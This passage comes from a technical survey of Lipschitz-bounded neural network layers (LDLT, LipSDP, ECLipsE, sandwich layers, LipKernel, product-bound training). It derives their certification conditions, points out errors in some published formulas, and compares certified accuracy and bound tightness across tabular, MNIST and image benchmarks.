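| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.68 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the full inequality, a moderate skip of 0.5 does not reduce the room for the residual branch, even with two inner layers. Near an exact skip, both methods leave the branch little room, but with the Gershgorin bounds most of that room is already gone at much weaker skips.

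### Completing the square, block by block

*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, replaces the row sums with a factorisation. It writes a symmetric matrix as LDLᵀ, where L is lower triangular with identity blocks on its diagonal and D is block diagonal. This amounts to completing the square one layer at a time. Since L is always invertible, the original matrix is positive definite exactly when every block D₁, D₂, … of D is, so each layer needs to meet only its own condition.

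Juston and colleagues set all the multipliers to I and assume slopes between 0 and 1. For a bound of 1, the blocks before the last one are

D₁ = I − HᵀH

Dⱼ₊₁ = 2I − CⱼDⱼ^(-1)Cⱼᵀ for j = 1, …, N − 1.

Training needs weights that keep these blocks positive. Start from any free matrix V and a positive number α, and let

M = V(αI + VᵀV)^(-1/2).

The spectral norm of M is ‖V‖/√(α + ‖V‖²), which is below 1 for every V. Using one such matrix as the skip H makes D₁ positive definite. Each inner layer uses Cⱼ = √2·MⱼDⱼ^(1/2), where Mⱼ is built from its own free matrix. Then CⱼDⱼ^(-1)Cⱼᵀ = 2MⱼMⱼᵀ, so the next block is 2(I − MⱼMⱼᵀ), which is also positive definite. The outgoing matrix G is chosen last because its condition depends on all the earlier blocks.

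The inverses can be computed without matrix inversion, because 2(I − MⱼMⱼᵀ) equals 2α(αI + VⱼVⱼᵀ)^(-1), whose inverse is (αI + VⱼVⱼᵀ)/(2α). The square roots take more computation. A symmetric square root requires an eigenvalue decomposition, which takes about 8n³/3 operations for a matrix of size n. Juston and colleagues instead use a Cholesky factor, an upper triangular matrix R with RᵀR = αI + VᵀV, which takes about n³/3 operations. The matrices VR^(-1) and V(αI + VᵀV)^(-1/2) differ only by a rotation on the right, so they have the same singular values. As V varies, both formulas produce the same set of matrices.

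### What the factorisation covers

Juston and colleagues claim that, for a fixed architecture and Lipschitz bound, their construction reaches exactly the weights that satisfy the semidefinite condition, apart from degenerate cases of measure zero. Fixing the multipliers at I already weakens this claim. Without a skip connection, C₁ = 10 and G = 0.1 give the 1-Lipschitz function 0.1·σ(10x), which the semidefinite condition certifies with a multiplier of 0.01 but not with 1. With ReLU, no function is lost in this example, because C₁ = 1 and G = 1 compute the same function and pass with a multiplier of 1, but 0.1·tanh(10x) has no such substitute.

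The degenerate cases also matter, despite their small measure, because they include CPL and SLL. Both layers have an exact identity skip, H = I. When the bound is 1, this makes D₁ zero, so D₁ has no inverse and the recursion cannot start. The construction therefore allows deeper residual blocks than CPL and SLL but does not include those layers as special cases.

A more serious problem lies in the last diagonal block. By the paper's own formula for L, the final step has to subtract

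(J + C_N)D_N^(-1)(J + C_N)ᵀ,

where J carries the combined effect of G and the skip. The printed formula subtracts only JD_N^(-1)Jᵀ and C_ND_N^(-1)C_Nᵀ and omits the two cross products. Without them, the condition can accept a block that expands distances.

A residual block with one input, two inner ReLU layers and no biases shows this. Let H = 0.5, C₁ = 1, C₂ = 0.8 and G = 0.7. The first two blocks in the test are 0.75 and about 0.67, and the printed formula gives 0.06 for the last one. All three are positive, so the residual block passes. But for positive inputs both neurons are active, and the slope is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.06, which exceeds the bound of 1. With the cross products included, the last block is negative and the residual block correctly fails the test.

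The omitted products are also the only terms that depend on whether the correction opposes the skip. For the same H, C₁ and C₂, the printed condition allows G between about −0.72 and 0.72, but the correct range is about −1.22 to 0.42. The printed condition is therefore too permissive when the correction reinforces the skip and too strict when it opposes it. Completing the square once more fixes the mistake by centring the permitted values of G on a computed matrix (−0.4 in this example) instead of zero.

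### Results on 121 tabular data sets

Juston and colleagues tested two versions of their construction, the residual block (LDLT-R) and a chain of layers without a skip connection (LDLT-L). They used 121 classification tasks from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small data sets from fields such as physics, geology and biology. They compared both versions with AOL, orthogonal, SLL and sandwich layers. Sandwich layers come from *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* and place the activation between two jointly constrained matrices.

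Every network had four hidden layers, each 32 to 512 units wide depending on the data set. Training used an ordinary cross-entropy loss, weighted to balance the classes, for at most 100 passes through the data, with four-fold cross-validation. The largest SLL and LDLT-R networks had 1.08 and 1.06 million parameters, respectively. The largest sandwich network had 1.52 million, and the largest AOL and orthogonal networks had about 0.69 million each.

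The table gives each method's average rank among the six across the data sets, where 1 is best.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 2.57 | 2.02 | 1.93 | 1.91 |
| LDLT-R | 3.44 | 2.72 | 2.63 | 2.55 |
| SLL | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.41 | 3.31 |
| Orthogonal | 3.83 | 3.42 | 3.38 | 3.47 |
| LDLT-L | 2.43 | 3.79 | 4.06 | 4.20 |
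| AOL | 5.11 | 5.64 | 5.60 | 5.56 |

Sandwich layers had the best rank at every certified radius. LDLT-L matched them on ordinary accuracy, with both averaging 72.2%, but had much lower certified accuracy. At a radius of 72/255, LDLT-L averaged 42.9%, compared with 55.9% for sandwich layers and 52.9% for LDLT-R.

Juston and colleagues report that LDLT-R improved on SLL by 3 to 13%. This is presumably a relative gain, because the two can hardly have differed by 13 percentage points. At a radius of 1, LDLT-R averaged 21.7% certified accuracy, and orthogonal layers, which ranked slightly below SLL, averaged 19.7%. The advantage over SLL was small on a typical data set. The median difference was 1.2 percentage points at a radius of 36/255 and 1.9 at 72/255, where LDLT-R won on 83 data sets and lost on 38. The median difference in ordinary accuracy was 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

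The certified figures for LDLT-R may not hold if the code follows the printed formula for G, because some of the trained networks could then have Lipschitz constants above 1, which would invalidate their certificates. Training exploited a similar gap in the first SLL code, so the advantage over SLL needs to be checked with a correct last block. The LDLT-L results don't have this problem, because the cross products are zero without a skip connection.

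### From tables to images

Even with valid certificates, these results would be weak evidence about image classifiers. The UCI tasks had between 3 and 262 input features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The radii are not comparable either, because their effect on tabular data depends on how each column was scaled. A distance of 36/255, or about 0.14, might be trivial in one data set and enough to change the correct answer in another.

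The choice of loss may also have affected the ranking. In their image experiments, Araujo and colleagues added an offset to the cross-entropy loss to reward larger gaps between scores, and found that its size shifts the balance between ordinary and certified accuracy. The UCI comparison used no offset, and AOL, which Prach and Lampert had trained with one, came last at every radius.

The main obstacle is convolution. Juston and colleagues propose applying the Fourier transform and constraining each frequency separately. This requires complex numbers, which double the size of the matrices in their implementation. They say training on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet takes a prohibitive amount of computation, and they report no image results. They also warn that deep residual versions are numerically unstable without more robust Cholesky routines.

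Others have scaled residual networks to large images by simplifying the block. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* reports that fast Lipschitz bounds for conventional residual blocks are loose, and introduces Linear ResNet. If the correction in a block is a linear map Kx, the skip and the correction combine into the matrix I + K, whose spectral norm is the block's exact Lipschitz constant. The non-linearity can then follow the block. With this design and a new loss function, the paper extended fast deterministic certificates to ImageNet for the first time.

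## One inequality for a whole feedforward network

Without skip connections, a stack of layers is an ordinary feedforward network, and a single matrix inequality can cover all of its layers together. This inequality is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019 and which Theorem 4 later extended to layers with a skip connection. Take a network with two hidden layers:

z₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), z₂ = σ(W₂z₁ + b₂), f(x) = W₃z₂ + b₃.

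Each weight matrix here multiplies the values from the layer before, so W₁ takes the place of Wᵀ in the residual layer. Let d be the change in the input, and let q₁ and q₂ be the resulting changes in z₁ and z₂. If σ is slope-restricted on [0, 1], the network is L-Lipschitz whenever non-negative diagonal matrices Λ₁ and Λ₂ make this matrix positive semidefinite:

| | d | q₁ | q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
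| **d** | L²I | −W₁ᵀΛ₁ | 0 |
| **q₁** | −Λ₁W₁ | 2Λ₁ | −W₂ᵀΛ₂ |
| **q₂** | 0 | −Λ₂W₂ | 2Λ₂ − W₃ᵀW₃ |

To see why, write p₁ = W₁d and p₂ = W₂q₁ for the changes in the neurons' inputs. Multiplying the matrix on both sides by the stacked vector (d, q₁, q₂) gives

L²‖d‖² − ‖W₃q₂‖² − 2(p₁ᵀΛ₁q₁ − q₁ᵀΛ₁q₁) − 2(p₂ᵀΛ₂q₂ − q₂ᵀΛ₂q₂) ≥ 0.

Slope restriction makes both brackets non-negative, so ‖W₃q₂‖ ≤ L‖d‖. Each additional hidden layer adds one block row, one block column and one diagonal multiplier. The matrix is block-tridiagonal, meaning its nonzero blocks appear only on or next to the diagonal.

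The weights of a trained network are known, so the only unknowns are L² and the entries of the multipliers. Because the matrix is linear in these unknowns, minimising L² is a semidefinite program. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for small ReLU networks, so the practical goal is a good upper bound.

The LipSDP bound is never worse than the product bound, because LipSDP optimizes over the multipliers and, as *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* points out, the product bound corresponds to one particular choice of them. In the form above, that choice is Λ₂ = ‖W₃‖²I and Λ₁ = ‖W₂‖²‖W₃‖²I, which satisfies the inequality with L = ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖‖W₃‖.

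### Which multipliers are allowed

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of the program. LipSDP-Layer has one unknown per layer, so every Λₖ is a multiple of the identity. LipSDP-Neuron has one unknown per neuron. LipSDP-Network adds an unknown for every pair of neurons, which makes the multiplier a full matrix. They presented LipSDP-Network as the most accurate of the three.

LipSDP-Network uses the false inequality between neurons described earlier, so Pauli and colleagues could make it certify an arbitrarily small L for the two-neuron tanh network that imitates the cosine. Only the two versions with diagonal multipliers are valid.

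A diagonal multiplier gives a sensible bound of 1 for the same network, which has incoming weights −1 and −1 and outgoing weights −1 and 1. With one hidden layer, the LipSDP matrix has only the blocks for d and q₁, and its last block is 2Λ₁ − W₂ᵀW₂. For Λ₁ = I and L = 1, every entry of the 3 × 3 matrix is 1, so the quadratic expression is (d + q₁₁ + q₁₂)², where q₁₁ and q₁₂ are the changes in the two neurons. No smaller L works. The product bound is 2, because both weight matrices have norm √2.

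The steepest slope of this network is about 0.93, slightly below the certified bound of 1. LipSDP does not use the biases, so its bound must hold for any choice of them, and moving the two biases further apart brings the steepest slope arbitrarily close to 1.

### What the solver costs

Fazlyab and colleagues timed their program on a 9-core processor. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000, so six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long. LipSDP-Layer was faster, at 473 seconds for 3,000 neurons.

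They also bounded a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes. They split it into five-layer pieces, bounded each piece separately and multiplied the bounds. The result is a valid bound, but multiplying brings back the looseness of the product bound at every cut.

A better way of cutting uses the block-tridiagonal pattern, which is an example of chordal sparsity. Such a matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices that each cover just two neighbouring blocks. For LipSDP, this means finding symmetric matrices X₁, X₂, … that pass information from one layer to the next. Every hidden layer k then has its own condition:

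| | qₖ₋₁ | qₖ |
|---|---|---|
| **qₖ₋₁** | Xₖ₋₁ | −WₖᵀΛₖ |
| **qₖ** | −ΛₖWₖ | 2Λₖ − Xₖ |

Here q₀ is d, X₀ is L²I, and the last X is W₃ᵀW₃ in the two-layer example. The small matrices sum to the large one because each Xₖ enters once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign.

This step loses no accuracy. For a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons, the full LipSDP matrix has 10,100 rows, while each small one has 200. But the solver has to find about half a million additional unknowns, the entries of the Xₖ. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, by Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester, credits Xue and colleagues with applying this decomposition to Lipschitz bounds in 2022.

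The matrices Xₖ also have a geometric meaning. The condition for layer k implies

qₖᵀXₖqₖ ≤ qₖ₋₁ᵀXₖ₋₁qₖ₋₁,

so the layer does not increase a weighted length, where the weights may differ between directions and change from layer to layer. Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, call such a layer incrementally dissipative, a term from control theory. They illustrate it on a small network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Enclosing the possible changes in the hidden layer in an ellipse gave a Lipschitz bound of 1 for the network. Enclosing them in a circle, as an ordinary Lipschitz constant does, gave a bound of almost 2.

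### Going through the layers once

The small conditions still require a solver if all the Xₖ are unknown at once. A cheaper approach fixes them one after another, using the Schur complement. Consider a symmetric matrix with blocks P and N on its diagonal and M in the top-right corner. If P is positive definite, completing the square shows that the whole matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when N − MᵀP^(-1)M is. Applied to layer k, this gives

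Xₖ ⪯ 2Λₖ − ΛₖWₖXₖ₋₁^(-1)WₖᵀΛₖ.

We start with X₀ = I, choose Λ₁, set X₁ to the largest value allowed, and repeat for each later hidden layer. The Lipschitz bound is the smallest L for which the last weight matrix W satisfies WᵀW ⪯ L²X, where X is the matrix from the last hidden layer. Starting from I instead of L²I only rescales the multipliers.

ECLipsE (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) works through the network in this way, solving a small semidefinite program at each layer. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, computes Λₖ from a formula, so it needs no solver.

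Choosing Λₖ is the problem that earlier sections solved for single layers. Let M = Xₖ₋₁^(-1/2)Wₖᵀ and T = 2Λₖ^(-1). The right-hand side above is positive definite exactly when T − MᵀM is positive definite. ECLipsE-Fast uses T = 2‖M‖²I, twice the value used in spectral normalisation. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds*, published in 2025, allows any factor above 1 in place of 2 and also tries the other familiar formulas for T.

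For the cosine network, the recursion with factor t gives a Lipschitz bound of √t. ECLipsE-Fast uses t = 2 and certifies 1.41, while factors closer to 1 approach the optimal bound of 1. If the outgoing weights are changed from (−1, 1) to (1, 1), the two neurons reinforce each other and the bound becomes t/√(t − 1). This has a minimum of 2 at t = 2 and grows without limit as t approaches 1. The best multiplier for a layer therefore depends on later layers, which a single forward pass has not yet reached when it chooses the multiplier.

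The table shows the bounds on two networks from the paper. One has three layers of 100 neurons and was trained on handwritten digits, and the other has 100 layers of 100 neurons with random weights. Every formula except ECLipsE-Fast has a constant to tune.

| Formula for T | Trained, 3 layers | Random, 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the squared norm (ECLipsE-Fast) | 18.79 | 74.57 |
| Tuned multiple of the squared norm | 17.40 | 74.57 |
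| Multiple of the row sums | 18.23 | 67.64 |
| Multiple of the weighted row sums | 17.71 | 91.33 |
| Diagonal of MᵀM plus a multiple of the remainder's norm | 17.32 | 74.40 |

Weighted row sums gave tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast on the trained network and clearly looser ones on the random network. The best multiple of the squared norm was about 1.5 for the trained networks, but the same value made the bounds worse for the deep random ones. The paper therefore recommends computing all the bounds and reporting the smallest, which is valid because each one is proven. The gains over ECLipsE-Fast in the table are about 8% and 9%. Both versions with row sums also ran faster than ECLipsE-Fast, because adding entries takes less time than finding a largest singular value.

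### From checking a network to building one

A bound computed after training may be too large to be useful. Enforcing a fixed bound during training is better, but the weights are then unknown as well as the multipliers, and LipSDP contains their products ΛₖWₖ. The set of permitted weights is not convex.

Pauli and colleagues had tried a direct approach in 2020. They fixed the multipliers, which makes a rearranged form of the inequality linear in the weights, and kept two copies of the weights. In each round of training, they adjusted one copy to reduce the loss, solved a semidefinite program to put the other copy within the permitted set, and moved the two copies closer together. The second copy satisfied the Lipschitz bound in every round. But each round required a semidefinite solver, and Wang and Manchester report that such methods become a bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons.

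Their own solution is a formula that produces permitted weights from free parameters. It uses the sandwich layer

h(x) = √2AᵀΨσ(√2Ψ^(-1)Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

For n neurons, A is an n by n matrix, B has n rows and one column per input, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. This is the case H = 0 of Theorem 4, whereas SLL is a case with H = I. The incoming weights are √2Ψ^(-1)B and the outgoing weights are √2AᵀΨ. With the multiplier Λ = Ψ², the matrix in Theorem 4 becomes

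| | d | q |
|---|---|---|
| **d** | I | −√2BᵀΨ |
| **q** | −√2ΨB | 2Ψ² − 2ΨAAᵀΨ |

Its Schur complement is

2Ψ² − 2ΨAAᵀΨ − 2ΨBBᵀΨ = 2Ψ(I − AAᵀ − BBᵀ)Ψ = 0.

Zero is positive semidefinite, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz, and the inequality holds with equality. The paper's main text gives the multiplier as Ψ²/2, which would not work here, but the proofs in its appendix use Ψ².

With a single neuron, A and B are two numbers a and b with a² + b² = 1. If a = 0.6, b = 0.8 and Ψ = 1, the incoming weight is about 1.13, the outgoing weight is about 0.85, and the slope of an active ReLU neuron is 2ab = 0.96. This slope never exceeds 1, because 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 1. The incoming weight can therefore be above 1, as long as the outgoing weight is small enough to keep their product at or below 1.

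The matrix Ψ changes the shape of the activation. For tanh, a diagonal entry ψ replaces tanh(v) with ψ·tanh(v/ψ), which is still slope-restricted but levels off at larger |v| when ψ is large. Wang and Manchester describe this as a way to search over a rich set of activations. For ReLU, the factors ψ and 1/ψ cancel except for their effect on the bias, so Ψ adds no new functions. Their experiments used ReLU by default.

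### Producing A and B from free parameters

Training needs matrices that satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I after every update. Earlier, the Cayley transform turned a free square matrix into an orthogonal one. An extended version starts from a free square matrix X and a free rectangular matrix Y, and sets

Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY,

Aᵀ = (I − Z)(I + Z)^(-1), Bᵀ = −2Y(I + Z)^(-1).

The inverse always exists, because the symmetric part of I + Z is I + YᵀY, which is positive definite. To check the condition on A and B, multiply AAᵀ + BBᵀ by (I + Z)ᵀ on the left and by I + Z on the right. The result is

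(I − Z)ᵀ(I − Z) + 4YᵀY = I − Z − Zᵀ + ZᵀZ + 4YᵀY.

Since Z + Zᵀ = 2YᵀY, this equals I + Z + Zᵀ + ZᵀZ, which is (I + Z)ᵀ(I + Z). Multiplying by the inverse of (I + Z)ᵀ on the left and the inverse of I + Z on the right leaves I. For one neuron with one input, X has no effect. In that case, Y = 0.5 gives Z = 0.25, A = 0.6 and B = −0.8.

Each dense layer thus needs a matrix inverse at every training step, but training times were still manageable. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one pass through the training data took a small network 19 seconds with sandwich layers, 18 with AOL and 20 with orthogonal layers. The largest networks of the same design took 78, 73 and 55 seconds, respectively.

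### Every network that LipSDP can certify

When sandwich layers follow one another, the outgoing weights of one layer multiply the incoming weights of the next, with no activation between them. The product is the weight matrix of an ordinary feedforward network:

Wₖ = 2Ψₖ^(-1)BₖAₖ₋₁ᵀΨₖ₋₁.

Neighbouring weight matrices therefore share parameters. The matrix Ψₖ appears in both Wₖ and Wₖ₊₁, and the condition AₖAₖᵀ + BₖBₖᵀ = I ties the Bₖ in Wₖ to the Aₖ in Wₖ₊₁. To get a Lipschitz bound of L instead of 1, the network multiplies both its input and the result of its last linear map by √L.

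Wang and Manchester prove that this construction is complete. A feedforward network satisfies the LipSDP inequality for a given L, with positive multipliers, if and only if its weights have this form. Since every sandwich network satisfies LipSDP, the less obvious direction is to recover the parameters from a given network and its multipliers. Set Ψₖ = Λₖ^(1/2) and go through the layers in order. If Aₖ₋₁ is invertible, the formula for Wₖ determines Bₖ:

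Bₖ = ½ΨₖWₖΨₖ₋₁^(-1)(Aₖ₋₁ᵀ)^(-1).

We then choose Aₖ so that AₖAₖᵀ = I − BₖBₖᵀ. This requires the right-hand side to be positive semidefinite, which the Schur complement of LipSDP at layer k guarantees. The Cayley transform cannot produce a matrix A with an eigenvalue of −1, but we can avoid such cases by rotating Aₖ and Bₖ₊₁ together, which leaves every weight matrix unchanged.

A chain of separately 1-Lipschitz sandwich layers can reach every network that a joint inequality certifies, because the layers pass the hidden values zₖ to one another in the coordinates √2AₖᵀΨₖzₖ. Ordinary length in these coordinates equals the weighted length that Xₖ = 2ΨₖAₖAₖᵀΨₖ defines for zₖ. The layers' weights include this change of coordinates.

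Spectral normalisation, AOL and orthogonal layers instead limit each whole weight matrix to a norm of 1, and this excludes networks that LipSDP accepts. In the cosine network, one neuron makes the function rise with a slope of up to 1 and the other makes it fall with a slope of up to 1, at different inputs. The incoming weights a₁, a₂ and outgoing weights c₁, c₂ of such a network produce slopes of up to |a₁c₁| and |a₂c₂|. If both weight vectors have length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

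|a₁c₁| + |a₂c₂| ≤ 1.

The rise and the fall have to share a total slope of 1, even though they never happen in full at the same input. Pauli, Wang and colleagues normalised the two weight matrices of this network, which divides each by √2, and readjusted the biases. The new network has a slope of at most 1/2 and fitted the cosine visibly worse. In larger networks, the product of the weight matrices' norms can be considerably larger than the certified bound. Wang and Manchester trained a sandwich network with a certified bound of 1 and a norm product of about 65.9.

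The sandwich parameterization is complete relative to LipSDP's bound, not the true Lipschitz constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. LipSDP gives its weights a bound of 2 because the bound must hold for any biases, and a bias of 1 on both neurons produces a slope of 2 near zero. A sandwich network with a bound of 1 therefore cannot have these weights, even when the biases are zero.

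### Convolutions with an ordinary kernel

Sandwich layers also work for convolutions with circular padding, but the construction treats each frequency separately. For a 32 × 32 image, symmetry leaves 544 frequencies, and every training step inverts one complex matrix for each. As with other layers built in the frequency domain, training does not produce a small kernel.

LipKernel avoids this by describing a convolution as a state-space model, a form from control theory, which steps through the signal and stores a few recent values as its state. For example, the kernel (2, 1, −1) computes 2u[i] + u[i − 1] − u[i − 2] at position i. Its state holds the two previous inputs, and each step replaces the older one with the current input. The kernel entries appear only in the rule that computes the output from the state and the current input.

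The condition for a layer then also needs a positive definite matrix P, which assigns an energy sᵀPs to a change s in the state. At every position, the inequality requires that the weighted squared change in the output plus the increase in energy be at most the weighted squared change in the input. Summing over all positions cancels the intermediate energies. Since the energy starts at zero and cannot be negative, the total weighted squared change in the output is at most that in the input.

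The size of this inequality depends on the kernel size and the number of channels, not on the image size. For a 3 × 3 kernel with 32 input and 32 output channels, its matrix has 192 rows, while the full weight matrix for a 32 × 32 image has 32,768.

Images have two directions to scan, so LipKernel uses the Roesser model, which keeps one state for each direction. There is no general formula for P in such a model, but Pauli and colleagues found one for convolutions. A convolution keeps each value in memory for only a fixed number of steps, so a sum that would otherwise be infinite has finitely many terms. They then choose the multiplier with the weighted row sums of SLL and produce the remaining kernel entries with the Cayley transform. Choosing the multiplier this way can be stricter than necessary because the row sums don't account for signs. For dense layers, the formula is the same as in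 a sandwich network.

After training, LipKernel produces an ordinary small kernel that any standard program can run. The method also allows zero padding and covers pooling layers, which shrink an image by taking the average or maximum of neighbouring values.

Pauli and colleagues measured how long layers with random weights take to process an input, varying the number of channels, image size and kernel size. LipKernel took from under 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds. Sandwich and orthogonal layers that work in the frequency domain took from about 10 milliseconds to more than 10 seconds, and slowed down markedly as the image size and number of channels grew. Pauli and colleagues compare the gap to a robot reacting to camera images with 100 decisions per second versus one every ten seconds.

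The gap may be smaller in an optimized program. Pauli and colleagues include matrix inverses in the computation needed to run a sandwich layer, but these depend only on the weights, so a program could store them after training. It would still have to compute the Fourier transforms. The timing comparison also left out AOL, which, like LipKernel, produces an ordinary kernel and should run about as fast for a kernel of the same size.

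## How tight the certificates are and what the layers can represent

A valid Lipschitz bound can be far above a network's true Lipschitz constant, which makes every certified radius smaller than it could be. Even when the bound is exact, constraining the weights may leave the layers unable to express the function that would keep the classes furthest apart.

### Biases

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, show that because LipSDP ignores biases, its bound can get looser as the network gets wider. Their example network has one input and d ReLU neurons, where d is even. All incoming weights are 1, and the outgoing weights alternate between −1 and 1. If every bias is 1, the neurons all compute the same value and cancel, so the output is constant. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only the neurons with outgoing weight −1 are active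 for inputs between −1 and 1, and the slope there is −d/2.

For both networks, the product bound is d and the LipSDP bound is d/2. LipSDP is therefore exact for the alternating biases, but the other network has a Lipschitz constant of 0. LipSDP can also be very loose when the biases are less extreme. If they are spread out so that the neurons switch on one at a time, the slope alternates between −1 and 0, so the true constant is 1, while LipSDP still gives 50 for 100 neurons.

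Dead neurons, which are inactive for every input, have a similar effect. Kuang and colleagues give the example ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)), which is always zero but has a product bound of a million. No method that ignores biases can improve on this bound, because a bias of 1 on the outer neuron would produce a slope of −1,000,000 just to the right of zero. Kuang and colleagues also argue that this kind of looseness can multiply from layer to layer. But their examples are hand-built, and they do not measure how much of the looseness in trained networks comes from biases.

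A semidefinite program can account for biases if it is solved for one input at a time. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) bounds how far the output of a network with one hidden layer can move when the input stays within a fixed distance of a given point. It describes each ReLU neuron by its actual input u, which includes the bias, and its output v. These satisfy v ≥ 0, v ≥ u and v(v − u) = 0.

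Working with values instead of changes also rescues the inequality between neurons that was false in the original LipSDP. For the values of two ReLU neurons,

(vᵢ − vⱼ)² ≤ (uᵢ − uⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ)

is simply slope restriction, and it is true. In the network whose neurons cancel, all the inputs uᵢ are equal, so the inequality forces all the outputs vᵢ to be equal, and the program can certify that the network's output does not move.

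Ebihara and colleagues also derive a test that can show that a computed bound is exact, in which case it also gives the worst perturbation. However, each input needs its own semidefinite program, and these programs become intractable with hundreds of neurons. They therefore first replace the network with a smaller one that behaves identically near the chosen input.

### Rescaling neurons between layers

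Some of the looseness of the product bound comes from how a network's weights are scaled. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes the norms of the two weight matrices but not the function.

Suppose a network with one input and one output has two ReLU neurons with incoming weights 10 and 1 and outgoing weights 0.1 and 1. The product bound is √101 × √1.01, or 10.1. Dividing the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 makes all four weights 1 and lowers the product bound to 2, the true Lipschitz constant.

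Rescaling does not account for neurons whose effects offset each other. For the cosine network, the best bound from rescaling is still 2, while LipSDP gives 1. LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron accounts for these offsetting effects, and its bound does not depend on how the neurons are scaled.

Kuang and colleagues measured how much rescaling lowers the product bound. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST until it reached 97% test accuracy, then used a standard optimiser to find the scales that minimise the bound.

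| Method | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | Not reported |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling alone gave about 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. These results are for one network, and ECLipsE's time depends on the solver, which Kuang and colleagues ran at a very strict tolerance. ECLipsE also chooses its multipliers one layer at a time, so the full LipSDP bound could be lower than 17.88, which would make rescaling's share smaller. Kuang and colleagues say the difference nearly disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, but they give no figures.

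The same bound holds for tanh and other activations that act on each neuron separately with slopes between −1 and 1. Rescaling the weights of a tanh network would change its function, but the bound can use scaled matrices without altering the network. At any input, the activations multiply the signal by a diagonal matrix of slopes, which commutes with the diagonal scales Λ and Λ^(-1). The scales can therefore move past the slopes and into the neighbouring weight matrices.

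### Training under the product bound

Kuang and colleagues question whether the SDP-based layers are needed at all. They argue that the product bound is loose mainly because ordinary training does nothing to keep it tight. For example, two linear layers with weights diag(10, 1) and diag(0.1, 1) multiply to the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 10. Kuang and colleagues prove that when a chain of square matrices multiplies to the identity, the product bound reaches its minimum of 1 when every matrix stretches all directions equally. Penalising the bound during training should therefore push the weights towards values that make it tight.

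They combine this penalty with an activation designed to suit the product bound. It replaces each number v with two numbers,

λcos(v/λ) and λsin(v/λ),

where the positive scale λ is trained. The two derivatives are −sin(v/λ) and cos(v/λ), and their squares add up to 1, so the activation preserves the length of every small step. It also removes the need for biases inside the network. By the usual trigonometric identities, a sum of shifted sine waves w₁sin(x + b₁) + w₂sin(x + b₂) equals A·cos x + B·sin x for suitable A and B. If the two waves cancel, A and B are both zero, and the cancellation becomes visible in the weights.

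The product of the weight matrices' norms is a valid Lipschitz bound for such a network for any weights. Reaching a chosen target L depends on training, whereas Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL layers satisfy the target by construction. The training loss includes the bound multiplied by a penalty factor, and every 200 steps the program multiplies this factor by the current bound divided by L. One of the ten final cosine-sine classifiers still had a bound of 77.60, above the target of 77.43. Its certificate is valid at 77.60, and dividing the last weight matrix by 1.0023 would bring the bound down to the target.

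The classification experiment used MNIST and layers of width 100, with ten targets from 10 to 100. The table shows the training cross-entropy (lower is better) for five of these targets. The last two columns are for the networks trained with the penalty.

| Target L | Sandwich | AOL | CPL | SLL | ReLU | Cosine-sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.40 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.66 × 10⁻² | 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.95 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.30 × 10⁻³ | 5.48 × 10⁻⁴ |
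| 16.7 | 4.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.60 × 10⁻³ | 3.16 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.80 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.66 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 21.5 | 9.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.10 × 10⁻³ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.64 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 8.02 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.28 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.60 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.28 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.51 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.35 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

The cosine-sine network had the lowest loss at the seven largest targets, and CPL had the lowest at the three smallest. SLL and sandwich layers also had lower loss than the cosine-sine network at the two smallest targets. The plain ReLU network had surprisingly low loss at large targets, lower than sandwich layers at the three largest, which supports the claim that a penalised product bound need not be very loose.

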